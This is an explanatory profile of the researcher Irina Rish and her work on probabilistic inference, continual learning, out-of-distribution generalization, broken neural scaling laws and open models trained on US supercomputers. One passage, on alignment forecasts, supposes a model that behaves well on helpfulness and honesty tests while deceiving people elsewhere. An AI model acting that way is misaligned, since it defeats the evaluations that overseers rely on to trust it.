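# Irina Rish on scaling laws, open foundation models and alignment

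## Who is Irina Rish, and what did she work on before scaling?

Irina Rish is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. She now studies how neural networks change as they grow, a subject she took up around 2020, and she has led the training of openly released models on US government supercomputers. She previously worked on reasoning with probabilities, brain imaging, and neural networks that keep learning without forgetting.

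Irina Rish studied applied mathematics at the Gubkin Institute in Moscow and earned a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Irvine. She then spent two decades at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, working mostly between neuroscience and AI, before moving to Montreal in 2019, according to the biography on her lab's website. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, gave her one of its AI chairs that year and renewed it in 2024, according to its *Irina Rish* page. She also holds a larger award, the Canada Excellence Research Chair (CERC) in Autonomous AI, for which the Canadian government granted ten million dollars over seven years, from 2020 to 2027. The chair supports her CERC-AAI Lab, whose stated aim is to make AI more general, flexible and robust. In *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*, a keynote to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Rish (2024) said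 the group had more than forty students, postdocs, interns and collaborators.

She also has commercial ties that are relevant to her arguments about how AI should develop. Mila's *Irina Rish* page lists her as co-founder and CSO of Nolano.ai. Her lab's site lists her as an adviser to Nolano.ai on efficient models for time series, to 42.com on models for finance, and to MUUTAA on AI for healthcare supply chains. Neither biography dates these roles. The 42.com tie is probably more recent than the Nolano.ai one, because an older version of the lab's site links only to Nolano.ai, while the newer CERC-AAI Lab page lists both. It is unclear whether she still holds an office at Nolano.ai or only advises it, but the company works on the kind of model that her academic group studies.

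### Some terms

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data without a specific task in mind, then adapted to many tasks. Rish's usual example is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's performance changes with its size, data or computing power.

Continual learning means learning from a sequence of tasks or datasets without losing what was learned from the earlier ones. Neural networks are bad at this because training on a second task changes the weights that the first task relied on, and performance on the first can collapse. The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new.

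Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on data that differ systematically from the training data. A classifier lacks this ability if it works on photographs from one park but fails on photographs from another.

In the keynote, Rish said that generalization has been the main goal of statistics and machine learning from the beginning. Her papers from before she turned to scaling fit that description. Each deals with how to get a good answer about cases not yet seen when an exact method takes too much computation or requires data that nobody has.

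### Approximations with known and unknown damage

As a doctoral student, Rish worked with Rina Dechter at Irvine on belief networks. A belief network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as diseases, symptoms or transmitted bits, and whose arrows mark direct influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values for the nodes. A common task is to find the "most probable explanation", which is the jointly most likely set of values for everything unobserved, given the observed symptoms.

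An exact method called bucket elimination answers it one variable at a time. The method puts the variables in some order and places each table in the bucket of the last variable it mentions. It then processes the buckets from last to first. In each bucket, it multiplies the tables, maximizes over the bucket's variable, and passes the result, a new table over the remaining variables, to an earlier bucket. The size of these new tables limits the method. For n variables with d values each, time and memory grow as n · d^(w+1), where w (the "induced width") is the number of variables in the largest table that the procedure creates. With yes/no variables, a width of 20 means about two million combinations, and a width of 40 means about two trillion.

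Dechter and Rish (2003), in *Mini-Buckets*, put a ceiling on the size of those tables. When a bucket holds too many variables, they split its tables into small groups, the mini-buckets, and maximize each group separately. This rests on an inequality that holds for any two non-negative functions:

max over x of f(x) · g(x) ≤ (max over x of f(x)) · (max over x of g(x))

Suppose x has two possible values, with f = (0.9, 0.2) and g = (0.3, 0.8). The products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the true maximum is 0.27. Maximizing f and g separately gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is too high because f reaches its maximum at the first value of x and g at the second, as if each function had its own copy of x. The result can never be lower than the true maximum, so it is a valid upper bound.

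In their small example, one bucket involves five variables, and the exact method creates a table over four. Splitting that bucket in two gives two tables over two variables each. After the backward pass, a forward pass picks values one variable at a time, and the probability of that assignment is a lower bound on the highest possible probability. The user gets a candidate answer and an interval that contains the true optimum. In the toy case, the forward pass picks the first x, and the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.72. A parameter i caps the number of variables in a mini-bucket, so computation grows exponentially with i rather than with the width of the network. Once i is large enough for the whole bucket, the method is exact again.

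The scheme doesn't guarantee in advance how wide the interval will be. Dechter and Rish point out that approximation within a given error is itself NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The upper bound can also be trivial when the question is the probability of a single hypothesis given rare evidence. Still, they reported good performance on random networks, medical diagnosis networks and the decoding of noisy messages. In a 1997 conference version, *A Scheme for Approximating Probabilistic Inference*, they had already proposed also using the bounds to guide a search towards promising assignments. According to *Join-graph based cost-shifting schemes* (2012), work along that line produced some of the most powerful search engines for such models.

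At IBM, Rish studied a much cruder approximation, the naive Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for an example by treating its features as independent once the class is fixed. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, assumes that a spam message containing "free" is no more likely than other spam to contain "offer". The assumption is usually false, but the classifier often works well anyway. In *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier*, Rish (2001) investigated which properties of the data affect how well it works.

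She generated thousands of random classification problems, most with two features of ten values each, and gave the classifier the exact probabilities. This removed errors due to small samples and left only the damage from the false assumption. The damage did not grow with the strength of the dependence between the features, although one would expect it to. In problems without noise, the average error kept rising as the rarer class grew towards half of all cases, while the dependence peaked when that class made up about a tenth of them.

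The classifier did best when the features were independent, as one would expect, and also when they were completely dependent, with each feature a one-to-one function of the first and the classes equally common. To see why complete dependence can be harmless, suppose the first feature has probability 0.3 under class A and 0.2 under class B. The second feature repeats it, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and compares 0.09 with 0.04. The ratio is 2.25 when it should be 1.5, but A still scores higher, so the classifier picks the right class. The errors came when dependence was partial.

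Rish found that error was easier to predict from "information loss", the amount of the features' information about the class that disappears under the independence assumption. Across the noise-free problems, error and information loss followed nearly the same curve whether the features had five, ten or fifteen values. The relation weakened with noisy labels, and for one family of problems the loss was never positive, because counting the same evidence twice makes the features look more informative than they are. The study therefore explains when a false independence assumption is harmless in small, fully known problems, and is a partial guide for other problems.

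At IBM she also published a monograph on sparse modeling, which looks for predictors that use only a few of the available variables. She worked on brain imaging too, where a scan yields far more measurements than a study has subjects.

### Learning without forgetting

By the late 2010s, the models in Rish's work were neural networks and the scarce resource was memory, since an agent that learns for a long time cannot store everything it has seen. Rish and six co-authors asked how to make better use of a small store of old examples in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019.

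They start from gradients. The gradient of an example is the list of numbers that tells the training procedure how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example. Take two examples and compute the dot product of their gradients, which is positive when the two broadly point the same way. If it is positive, learning one example improves performance on the other, and the paper calls this transfer. If it is negative, learning one undoes some of the other. That is interference, and forgetting is interference with the past. The ideal objective for a pair of examples i and j is therefore

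loss(i) + loss(j) − α · (gradient of i · gradient of j)

where α sets how much agreement counts. Minimizing this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive in a large network.

Meta-Experience Replay (MER) approximates this with two older tools. The first is a replay buffer in which every example seen so far has the same chance of being stored, and the second is Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that adjusts a network so that it learns better later. At each step, MER draws several short batches, each containing the new example and some old ones. It trains on them one example at a time, then moves the weights only part of the way from their starting values to their final ones. Each gradient is computed after the previous example has changed the weights, so the sequence of updates reflects how the gradients affect one another. Averaged over random orders of the examples, the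 partial move pushes the gradients towards agreement without requiring second derivatives.

The main benchmark used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network learned twenty tasks in a row, each with 1,000 examples, and every task either rotated the digits by a different angle or scrambled their pixels in a different way. The score was the network's accuracy over all twenty tasks at the end. The strongest competing method was Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which also stores old examples but adjusts each new gradient separately so that it doesn't worsen performance on them.

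| Method | Stored examples | Rotated digits | Scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0 | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| GEM | 5,120 | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| MER | 5,120 | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| GEM | 200 | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| MER | 200 | 77.4% | 73.5% |

The lower rows matter more, because a buffer of 5,120 holds a quarter of all the training data. MER's lead at that size is about two points. With 200 examples, one per digit per task, the lead is 10 points on rotated digits and 18 on scrambled ones. Riemer and colleagues also checked the mechanism by measuring the average dot product between new and old gradients. It was clearly negative under ordinary replay on all three digit benchmarks they examined, and slightly positive under MER.

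Some of the gain came from plain replay. In the same paper, the group's versions of it already beat GEM without any meta-learning, partly because of how they filled the buffer. Meta-learning improved the results further, especially when the buffer was small. The tests were tiny by later standards, using digits, handwritten characters and two simple arcade games. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) lists Look-ahead MAML, which adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight, among the method's successors.

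Two related papers belong to the same effort. In *Beyond Backprop*, Choromanska, Cowen and colleagues (2018) trained networks without passing gradients back through all the layers. They gave each layer its own target values and alternated between adjusting the targets and the weights, which let all layers update in parallel. They reported somewhat faster early progress than standard methods and similar final accuracy. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review that Rish co-wrote, classifies the problems, methods and measures for agents that learn by trial and error in a changing world.

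### The cow on the beach

Continual learning aims to keep a network from forgetting what it learned earlier. A harder problem is handling new data that differs from the training data. In the standard example, a network trained to tell cows from camels learns to tell pastures from deserts instead, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass. It then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

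One proposed solution, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses training data from several "environments", such as photographs from different places. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. An animal's shape predicts its name everywhere, but how well grass predicts "cow" varies from place to place, so IRM should keep the shape and discard the grass. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, with Rish as the last of seven authors, investigated why IRM often fails on ordinary classification tasks.

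Their simplest case has two features, shape and background. Shape is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, so it fully determines the label. Background is also 0 or 1 and usually matches the shape, more often in some environments than in others. A classifier could give shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0.5, and label the animal a cow when the total exceeds 0.75. A cow on the wrong background scores 1 and a camel on the wrong background scores 0.5, so the classifier labels every training example correctly in every environment. It therefore passes IRM's test for invariance even though it still uses the background, and adding more environments of the same kind would not change this. But a camel on a background of strength 3, a value outside the training data, would score 1.5, so the classifier would label it a cow.

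Many classifiers pass the invariance test, including some that use the background. To select the one that ignores it, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the classifier's output carries. Among equally accurate classifiers, the one that uses shape alone has the lowest entropy (the least variation to encode), so it gets the smallest penalty. In practice, they add the variance of the output to the training objective as a computable stand-in for entropy.

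The bottleneck is not enough on its own either. If labels are noisy, a background that depends on the label may be both simpler than the shape and a better predictor of the label. Compression then favours the background, and only the invariance condition rules it out. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the two works in both situations for the linear problems they analyse, under stated assumptions about the data.

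The experiments are less tidy. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary training | Invariance only | Bottleneck only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape settles the label | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals, new locations) | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO (objects, changed backgrounds) | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

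On the digits, which fit the theory closely, the combination ranks at or near the top both times. On the two photographic sets, the bottleneck without invariance has the highest average. On Terra Incognita it beats ordinary training by almost seven points, but it leads the two methods that use invariance by only about two points, and the spreads between runs overlap. Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning for COCO, but a practitioner could just as well conclude that the invariance term was not helping there.

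The same paper contains a negative theorem that has held up better than the paper's method. In linear classification with cleanly separated classes, no algorithm can guarantee good results if the true features at test time can take values outside the range that training covered. This is because a second boundary fits the training data equally well but disagrees with the true one where there are no data. The paper also shows that ordinary training is enough if the training data cover every combination of shape and background that will occur, even for a classifier that relies on the background.

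Three years later Rish told her keynote audience that large-scale models had "kind of solved" out-of-distribution generalization. She was speaking loosely, since later in the talk she described the field's old problems as "if not solved, but greatly, greatly advanced" and said that robustness to deliberately misleading inputs remained a problem. The positive result from 2021 suggests why her remark is partly right. A model trained on images from the whole web has seen cows on beaches, so the old test case is no longer outside its distribution, and the model needs no special penalty to handle it. Scale supplied the coverage that the clever objectives were designed to do without. This doesn't mean that a model will cope with cases its data don't cover, and the negative theorem, though proved only for linear classifiers, gives a reason to doubt it.

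The problem also persisted in her own field. Mila lists among her publications *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, which treats brittle predictions from misleading correlations as a current problem. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still names the limited ability of reinforcement learning to generalize across tasks as a barrier to using it in changing, real-world settings. This is a survey's judgement about agents that learn by trial and error, not a test of large pretrained models on unfamiliar images, so it does not refute her claim about cows. It does count against a broader reading of her remark that includes the autonomous agents her chair exists to study.

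## How well can scaling laws predict what larger models will do?

Most machine learning papers compare methods in a table, where each method gets one score on a standard dataset. In her 2024 keynote, Rish argued that researchers should instead compare curves showing how each method improves with more data, more computing power or a larger model. She reasoned that a method that leads at today's scale may fall behind once data and hardware are cheaper.

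Her example comes from image recognition. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption about vision, because it slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and has to learn from data how they relate. Rish compared the built-in assumption to a prior in Bayesian statistics, a belief held before seeing the evidence. A good prior helps when data are scarce, but enough data will outweigh it. So convolutional networks should do better on small datasets and transformers on large ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern, with vision transformers beating ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, by a significant margin when both models and datasets are larger.

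That reversal may be due more to differences in computing budget than to architecture. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a series of convolutional networks on a very large collection of labelled images, using computing budgets that varied more than 200-fold. The networks improved steadily as the budget grew. After further training on the ImageNet benchmark, they matched the accuracy reported for vision transformers with comparable budgets. This weakens Rish's example but supports her method, since Smith and colleagues also scaled up a model family and looked at the whole curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, explains that the whole curve is needed because no single number can describe how two methods compare when their curves cross.

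For Rish, how well a method scales also bears on whether researchers should spend their careers on it. She likes to cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computing power have beaten specialized ones for seventy years. She said that if a method is too complicated to scale, maybe her students shouldn't be working on it.

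### Straight lines

The standard scaling curve is a power law:

y = a + b · x^(−c)

Here x is whatever grows (training examples, model parameters or computing power) and y is the error. Scaling can't reduce the error below the constant a, while b sets the height of the curve and c sets the rate of improvement. With a = 0 and c = 0.1, every tenfold increase in x cuts the error by about a fifth. The plot of y − a against x on logarithmic axes is a straight line, which can be extended to predict the error of a larger model.

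The idea of predicting performance from scale is much older than large language models. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues proposed a way to predict which classifiers were worth training on a whole database, to avoid the expense of training poor ones. Rish credits them with noticing that error follows a power law in small neural networks. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found the power law across a much wider range of dataset sizes, and in 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues found it for model size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere then showed in 2020 that the error of language models falls as a power law in each of data, model size and computing power, provided that the other two don't limit it. Developers could now compare designs cheaply before paying for a large training run. Rish, who is fond of scaling plots, called the resulting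 "scale is all you need" movement a religion.

### How the subject came to Mila

According to Rish, her student Ethan Caballero introduced scaling to Mila in early 2020. The subject was controversial there and had few enthusiasts. Caballero designed a T-shirt with the words "Scale is all you need. AGI is coming", and Rish says half of her class wore it.

The group began holding workshops in October 2021, according to the CERC in Autonomous AI Lab's *The 6th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2023). Kaplan gave an invited talk at one of them. The sixth, in New Orleans, covered whether capabilities and alignment compete or help each other, and included a panel on AI safety. The seventh was held jointly with a workshop on multilingual models in Vienna in July 2024, according to CERC-AAI Lab's *The 7th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). For the eighth, in San Diego on 5 and 6 December 2025,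 the organizers added the subtitle "Now with Inference!". The classic scaling laws describe only the initial training run, but the CERC in Autonomous AI Lab's *The 8th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) describes reinforcement learning and other later training as increasingly central. It lists the chip company Cerebras and the university MBZUAI as co-organizers.

Rish's course has widened in a similar way. It was called "Neural Scaling Laws" in early 2022 and "Towards AGI: Continual Learning, Scaling & Foundation Models" by autumn 2025. Scaling laws are still a central focus, according to the course page, Mila's *Towards AGI* (2025), but the syllabus also covers continual learning, training on large clusters, interpretability and AI systems that help design other AI systems. The reading list, *Neural Scaling Laws*, ranges from the paper by Cortes and colleagues to recent work on whether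 benchmark scores are predictable and whether language models really gain abilities suddenly.

### Putting breaks in the line

A power law can only fall at a steadily slowing rate, so it cannot describe abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In the original GPT-3 results, small models could not add multi-digit numbers at all, and the ability appeared only above a certain size. A power law also cannot describe double descent, where performance gets worse as models grow and then improves.

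Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. Rish and David Krueger, then at Cambridge, were the other two authors, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. They borrowed the idea from astrophysics, where researchers use "broken" power laws for data such as the energies of cosmic rays. A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) joins several power-law segments smoothly:

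y = a + b · x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i · f_i)

The first part is the old power law, with c0 as the slope of the first segment. The symbol ∏ means that the formula multiplies in one further factor for each break i. In each factor:

- d_i is the place on the x-axis where the break occurs.
- c_i is the change in slope at the break.
- f_i sets the sharpness. A small value gives a sudden turn and a large value a gradual one.

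Far below the break, x/d_i is tiny, so the factor is almost exactly 1. Far above it, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters and the two f_i in the exponents cancel, so the factor becomes (x/d_i)^(−c_i), which makes the line steeper by c_i.

For example, with one break and a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0.1, c1 = 0.4, d = 1,000,000 and f = 0.2, the slope is 0.1 before the break and 0.5 after it.

| x | Plain power law fitted below the break | Curve with the break |
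|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.200 | 0.079 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.158 | 0.025 |

A researcher who extrapolated from only the first two rows would overestimate the error at the largest scale by a factor of six. If c1 were −0.3 instead, the error would start to rise at the break, and a second break could make it fall again, which is how the formula reproduces double descent.

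### The tests

With one break, the formula has six constants, compared with three for a power law with a floor, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues say that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve in one variable, so they tested how well it extrapolates. They fitted the constants to results from smaller scales, then compared the formula's predictions for larger scales with measurements they had left out of the fit. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest also holding back the largest-scale points from the fitting data and using the number of breaks that best predicts them.

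The main comparison used a benchmark of scaling data compiled by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who also supplied the scores for four rival formulas. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each formula extrapolated best as the amount of training data grew.

| Formula | Image classification | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 2.8 | 10 |
| Power law with a floor | 4.2 | 5 |
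| Power law with a delayed start | 9.7 | 10 |
| Alabdulmohsin's curve from chance level to a floor | 13.9 | 0 |
| BNSL | 69.4 | 75 |

BNSL gave the best predictions in 50 of 72 image cases and 15 of 20 language cases. The image cases are less varied than their number suggests, because they combine four image collections with six networks and three numbers of labelled examples. In some cases, BNSL was much more accurate than the alternatives. For one big ResNet on ImageNet, with ten labelled examples per class, its typical prediction error was under 1%, compared with 3% for Alabdulmohsin's formula and about 13% for the power laws with and without a floor. In others, it was clearly less accurate. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, its error for one network was around 20%, compared with about 14% for the plain power law. Caballero and colleagues suspect that the fitting data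 there ended near or before a break, with too few points to tell a break from noise.

They then fitted the formula to published data from many other areas, including robotics, games, speech recognition and continual learning. For double descent, they used translation models whose error rose and fell with size, a pattern the four rival formulas cannot represent. In the longest extrapolation, they used OpenAI's published results for small models to predict how well GPT-4 would predict unseen code. GPT-4 used more than 100,000 times the computing power of the largest model in the fit. This is impressive, but they were predicting language-modelling loss, which tends to fall more smoothly than scores on tasks.

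Two cases concern alignment, and both use data from Anthropic. One measures how often crowdworkers preferred answers from models trained with human feedback to be helpful. The other measures the error rate on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The formula extrapolated both measures to larger models. Caballero and colleagues hope such forecasts could warn of behaviours like deception, but these two curves measure average approval and average test error. A model that behaved well on the test but deceived people elsewhere would score well on both.

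### What a sharp break hides

Unless otherwise stated, the data used to fit BNSL in the paper's plots include the region around a break. So the tests mostly show that BNSL can continue a curve that has already begun to turn, which is easier than predicting the turn. The main objection to the formula is that it cannot predict a sharp turn before it begins.

This is because sharp breaks, unlike gradual ones, leave practically no trace in earlier data. In the worked example, at x = 100,000, a tenth of the way to the break, the broken curve lies below the plain power law by less than one part in a million. No real experiment could detect that gap, since training runs that differ only in their random starting weights vary by far more. With a gentler break, f = 1, the gap at the same point would be nearly 4%, and enough repeated runs might reveal it.

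Caballero and colleagues measured this limit on four-digit addition. They trained a one-layer transformer on different numbers of examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The curve turned sharply at about 415 examples. To extrapolate the rest accurately, they needed results up to at least 720 examples, well past the turn. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to about 415. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a break that is sharp enough and far enough beyond the data.

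In the keynote, Rish called BNSL "the functional form to rule them all" and said that her group had seen nothing to contradict it. This is limited support, because BNSL can fit any smooth curve, so only failed extrapolations count against it. The paper includes some of these failures. Rish was more cautious about predicting transitions. "If stars align, it can do it now," she said, explaining that the addition example had practically no noise and many points to work from.

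Such conditions also require a lot of computing power. Each addition run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so it could be repeated a thousand times, which nobody can do with a frontier model. Caballero and colleagues warn that organizations with more computing power may get better forecasts than universities for this reason. They also acknowledge that a better forecasting tool could speed up AI capabilities more than safety, though they think it could help safety researchers predict how their own methods will perform at larger scales.

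### A warning sign in the first few hundred steps

If the curve doesn't show that a sudden change is coming, another measurement might. Rish pointed to physical systems that fluctuate more strongly before a phase transition, and to the fast oscillations that can precede an epileptic seizure. Her group looked for a similar signal in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts getting unseen examples right.

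Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained small two-layer transformers on arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. One task was addition modulo 97, where sums start again from zero at 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In one run, the network learned its training examples almost perfectly within 300 steps but took about 7,000 steps to do as well on examples it hadn't trained on. Whether this late improvement happens depends on settings such as the learning rate, and finding good settings is slow when each attempt takes thousands of steps.

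They noticed that the loss oscillated early in runs that later grokked. They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, removed the slow trend and measured the energy in what remained. They did this for a grid of learning rates and weight decays (a setting that keeps the weights small), and compared the results with the accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The two measures looked similar across the grid, so a researcher could stop unpromising runs after a few hundred steps.

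Their explanation is that the network moves along a narrow valley in the landscape of possible weights. The walls are steep, so it bounces between them, while the floor slopes so gently that progress towards the better solution is slow.

Rish told her audience that runs which grokked "always" showed these oscillations and the others did not. Notsawo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. High learning rates can increase oscillations without producing grokking, and the main evidence is a visual resemblance between two maps. Rish also described the signal as high-frequency, while the abstract refers to low frequencies. She did call the study work in progress. All of the tasks have a single correct answer, and Notsawo and colleagues left language and vision for later. The study also predicts only whether one network will improve with more training, not what a larger network will be able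 to do.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Users care about what a model can do, and its loss is only a proxy for that. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related language models' loss to their task scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) of the tasks. On the others, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

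This tested a simpler law than BNSL, in which the score is a linear function of the transformed loss. BNSL could describe the jumps and reversals once they had happened, but no formula can extract a trend from noise. Lourie and his co-authors cite the BNSL paper itself to show why small models can't be used to predict large ones when scores jump.

They also found that the shape of a curve can depend on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose and fell in one study but scaled cleanly in another. The two studies used similar training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A break in a curve is therefore hard to interpret, because it may come from the way the test was set up.

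The scoring rule can create a jump too. If a model must get all four digits of an answer right, it scores about 6% when it gets each digit right half the time and 66% when it gets each right 90% of the time. Steady progress on digits then looks like a sudden new ability. A softer score gives credit for making the right answer more probable. In tests on three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that one such score generally gave smoother trends than accuracy. Softer scores don't remove every break, though. Caballero and colleagues used one to track four-digit addition over the course of training and still needed two breaks.

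More careful small experiments also improve predictions. Kaplan's group concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than data, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the first rule trained their models on too little data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed that such results depend strongly on how settings like the learning rate are tuned. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune, so careless tuning distorts the part of the curve that researchers extrapolate from. Researchers fitting a BNSL could mistake that distortion for a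 break.

The 2026 paper relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. So a developer who can forecast loss perfectly can predict that two models will be equally capable, but if no model has reached that loss before, the developer still won't know what either will be able to do.

Rish has suggested where the missing information might be. In the keynote, she said that researchers should measure properties of the tasks, because more complex tasks probably need more scale, and should relate the information in the data to the model's capacity instead of counting examples and parameters. She also remarked that whales and elephants may have larger brains than humans without being more capable, so the way a system scales matters as well as its size. She took this further in later talks,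 discussing at a 2025 event why AI might need to move beyond transformers to brain-inspired systems, and speaking about continual and adaptive intelligence in *Beyond Scaling*, a 2026 talk. Measuring task complexity could explain why some abilities appear later than others, but the CommonsenseQA result suggests that it would not be enough, because the curve changed shape even though the task was nominally the same.

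## What has her group built on public supercomputers, and why does she want models to be open?

Studying how models change with scale requires training large ones, which most university groups could not do. In her keynote, Rish recalled that academics were happy to get a few GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. She suspected that this shortage made some of them hostile to scaling research. Physicists were already applying for time on government supercomputers, but few AI researchers knew they could do the same.

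Rish applied in 2022 to INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that awards time on its largest machines. She won 5.9 million GPU-hours on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to the project's page, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*. Her partners included EleutherAI and LAION, two non-profits that publish open models and datasets, as well as the Jülich research centre in Germany, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and IBM Research. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and a lab at ETH Zurich joined in 2023. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote in her announcement, *INCITE 2023 Award*, that the award was for 5.94 million hours on Nvidia's V100 chips, and that academics and non-profits often struggle to get this much computing power.

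By April 2024 the group had received more time on Summit and some on Frontier, a newer machine at Oak Ridge. The CERC in Autonomous AI Lab also lists several awards from ALCC, another Energy Department programme.

### What the award could buy

A back-of-the-envelope estimate, not a figure from Rish's lab, gives a sense of the award's size. It assumes that each GPU managed 40 trillion operations per second, about a third of a V100's theoretical peak:

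5.94 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 40 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations

OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so on paper the Summit award was enough to train two such models, with some computing time left over. By late 2026, leading companies could use far more. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That upper bound is nearly 120 times the whole Summit award. The gap is smaller for many of the models, because Anthropic added that they often used "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

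Rish told her audience that she had invited Jared Kaplan, who had recently co-founded Anthropic, to join an application for time on Frontier. He replied, "I don't need your forty thousand GPUs. We have some."

Hardware is only part of the difference between universities and companies. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the efficiency of recent Claude models, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If he is right, a university with the same number of chips would still need methods that companies may not publish.

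### State of the art for a week

In April and May 2023, the collaboration used Summit to train two language models, RedPajama-INCITE-3B and 7B, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training text came from RedPajama, a public dataset modelled on the one Meta used for its Llama models. CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects* gives a trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model. The 7B model card gives the same figure, but the 3B card gives 800 billion. The team was Rish, Huu Nguyen of Ontocord, Quentin Anthony of EleutherAI and Mila, and Dan Fu and Ce Zheng, who both worked with the company Together.

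The lab says that the 3B model has been the best of its size since its release, and that the 7B model, after fine-tuning, was the best of its size when it was released. Rish said in the keynote that the 7B model was state of the art for a week. Thousands of people downloaded each model every month, and developers got them running on devices as small as an iPhone.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 7B run needed about 4 × 10^22 operations, or 5% of the estimated award. The group had enough compute for more runs like it, but Rish concluded that open-source developers had done enough training from scratch and should build on each other's models instead.

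### Updating a model instead of retraining it

Companies that want a language model to learn from new data often combine it with the old data and train a new model from scratch. Continual pretraining instead continues training the existing model, but the model can forget what it learned before, a problem Rish had also faced in her earlier work on continual learning. She and her colleagues tested a remedy that combines simple techniques in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and Kshitij Gupta led the work as equal first authors, and Rish was the last author.

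Their remedy starts with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start and then lower it gradually, in this study to a tenth of its peak. Training therefore ends at a low rate, and a model that continues training at that rate adapts poorly to new data. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate back to its original peak and lowered it again while training on the new data. The models learned the new data better but forgot more of the old.

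To limit the forgetting, they used replay, drawing a fixed share of every training batch from the old dataset. Each replayed token took the place of a new one, so replay didn't require more compute.

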